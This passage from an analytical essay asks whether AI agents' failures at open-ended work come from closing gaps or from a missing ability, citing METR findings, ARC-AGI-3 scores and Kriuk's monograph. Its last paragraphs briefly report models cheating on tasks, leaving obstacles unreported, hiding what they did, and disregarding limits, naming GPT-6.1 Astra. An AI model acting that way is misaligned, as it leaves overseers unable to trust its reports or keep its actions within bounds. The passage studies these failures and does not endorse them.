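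These failures have two general explanations. One is that models have gaps that more scale, better context and broader training are closing. METR treats this as an open question, but its agent made partial progress on documentation and code quality, and METR thought these might be improving as fast as the code itself, from a lower starting point. The other explanation is that models lack a kind of ability that more scale, context and training won't provide. Roitblat believes general intelligence needs inventions nobody has made yet. Jaeger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because they think algorithms have nothing at stake.

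The self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) offers another version of the second view. Kriuk grants that scale has greatly increased the variety of tasks a model can handle, but argues that people still adapt the model to each task by choosing prompts and training settings, and that the model can't change its own structure. For example, a large language model doesn't turn into a decision tree when a problem suits one. Kriuk also argues that dependence on human specification hasn't shrunk, because building and running a leading model takes far more people in 2026 than a narrow system took in 2016.

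Neither argument is convincing as it stands. An agent that can write programs can write and run a decision tree instead of becoming one, much as Astra wrote programs to model the guards in its maze game. The number of people who build a model is also weak evidence of how much its users have to specify, since a large team can build a model that needs little instruction.

The two views do make different predictions.

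| Observation | If gaps are closing | If an ability is missing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How detailed a brief the model needs | Less detailed with each generation, even for unfamiliar work | Less detailed only for the kinds of work it trained on | OpenAI still advises users to spell out the outcome |
| Finding a hidden goal in a new setting | Improves steadily | Improves only in settings like those used for training | The best standard ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, perhaps partly through practice on similar games |
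| Work that passes tests but isn't fit for use | Becomes rarer | Remains common as test scores rise | Maintainers' approval rose more slowly than test scores, but the trend is weak |
| More context and memory | Prevents most failures | Supplies facts but doesn't improve choices | Helped Sol greatly in games, while METR's agent neglected conventions it could have read |

The third row needs some caution. METR found that scores based on maintainers' approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

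The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is the best evidence for closing gaps, at least for goals fixed in advance. The cheating, the unreported obstacles and perhaps the disregard for limits don't fit either view well, because in some of these cases the model seems to have known what people wanted. More context won't help a model that already has the relevant information, and an inability to interpret goals wouldn't explain why it hides what it has done.

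A third possibility is that training has rewarded something other than serving the goal. If so, these failures should become rarer when developers change what they reward, and could become more common when a model only gets better at finishing tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within its limits. That fits this explanation, though a single model is weak evidence.
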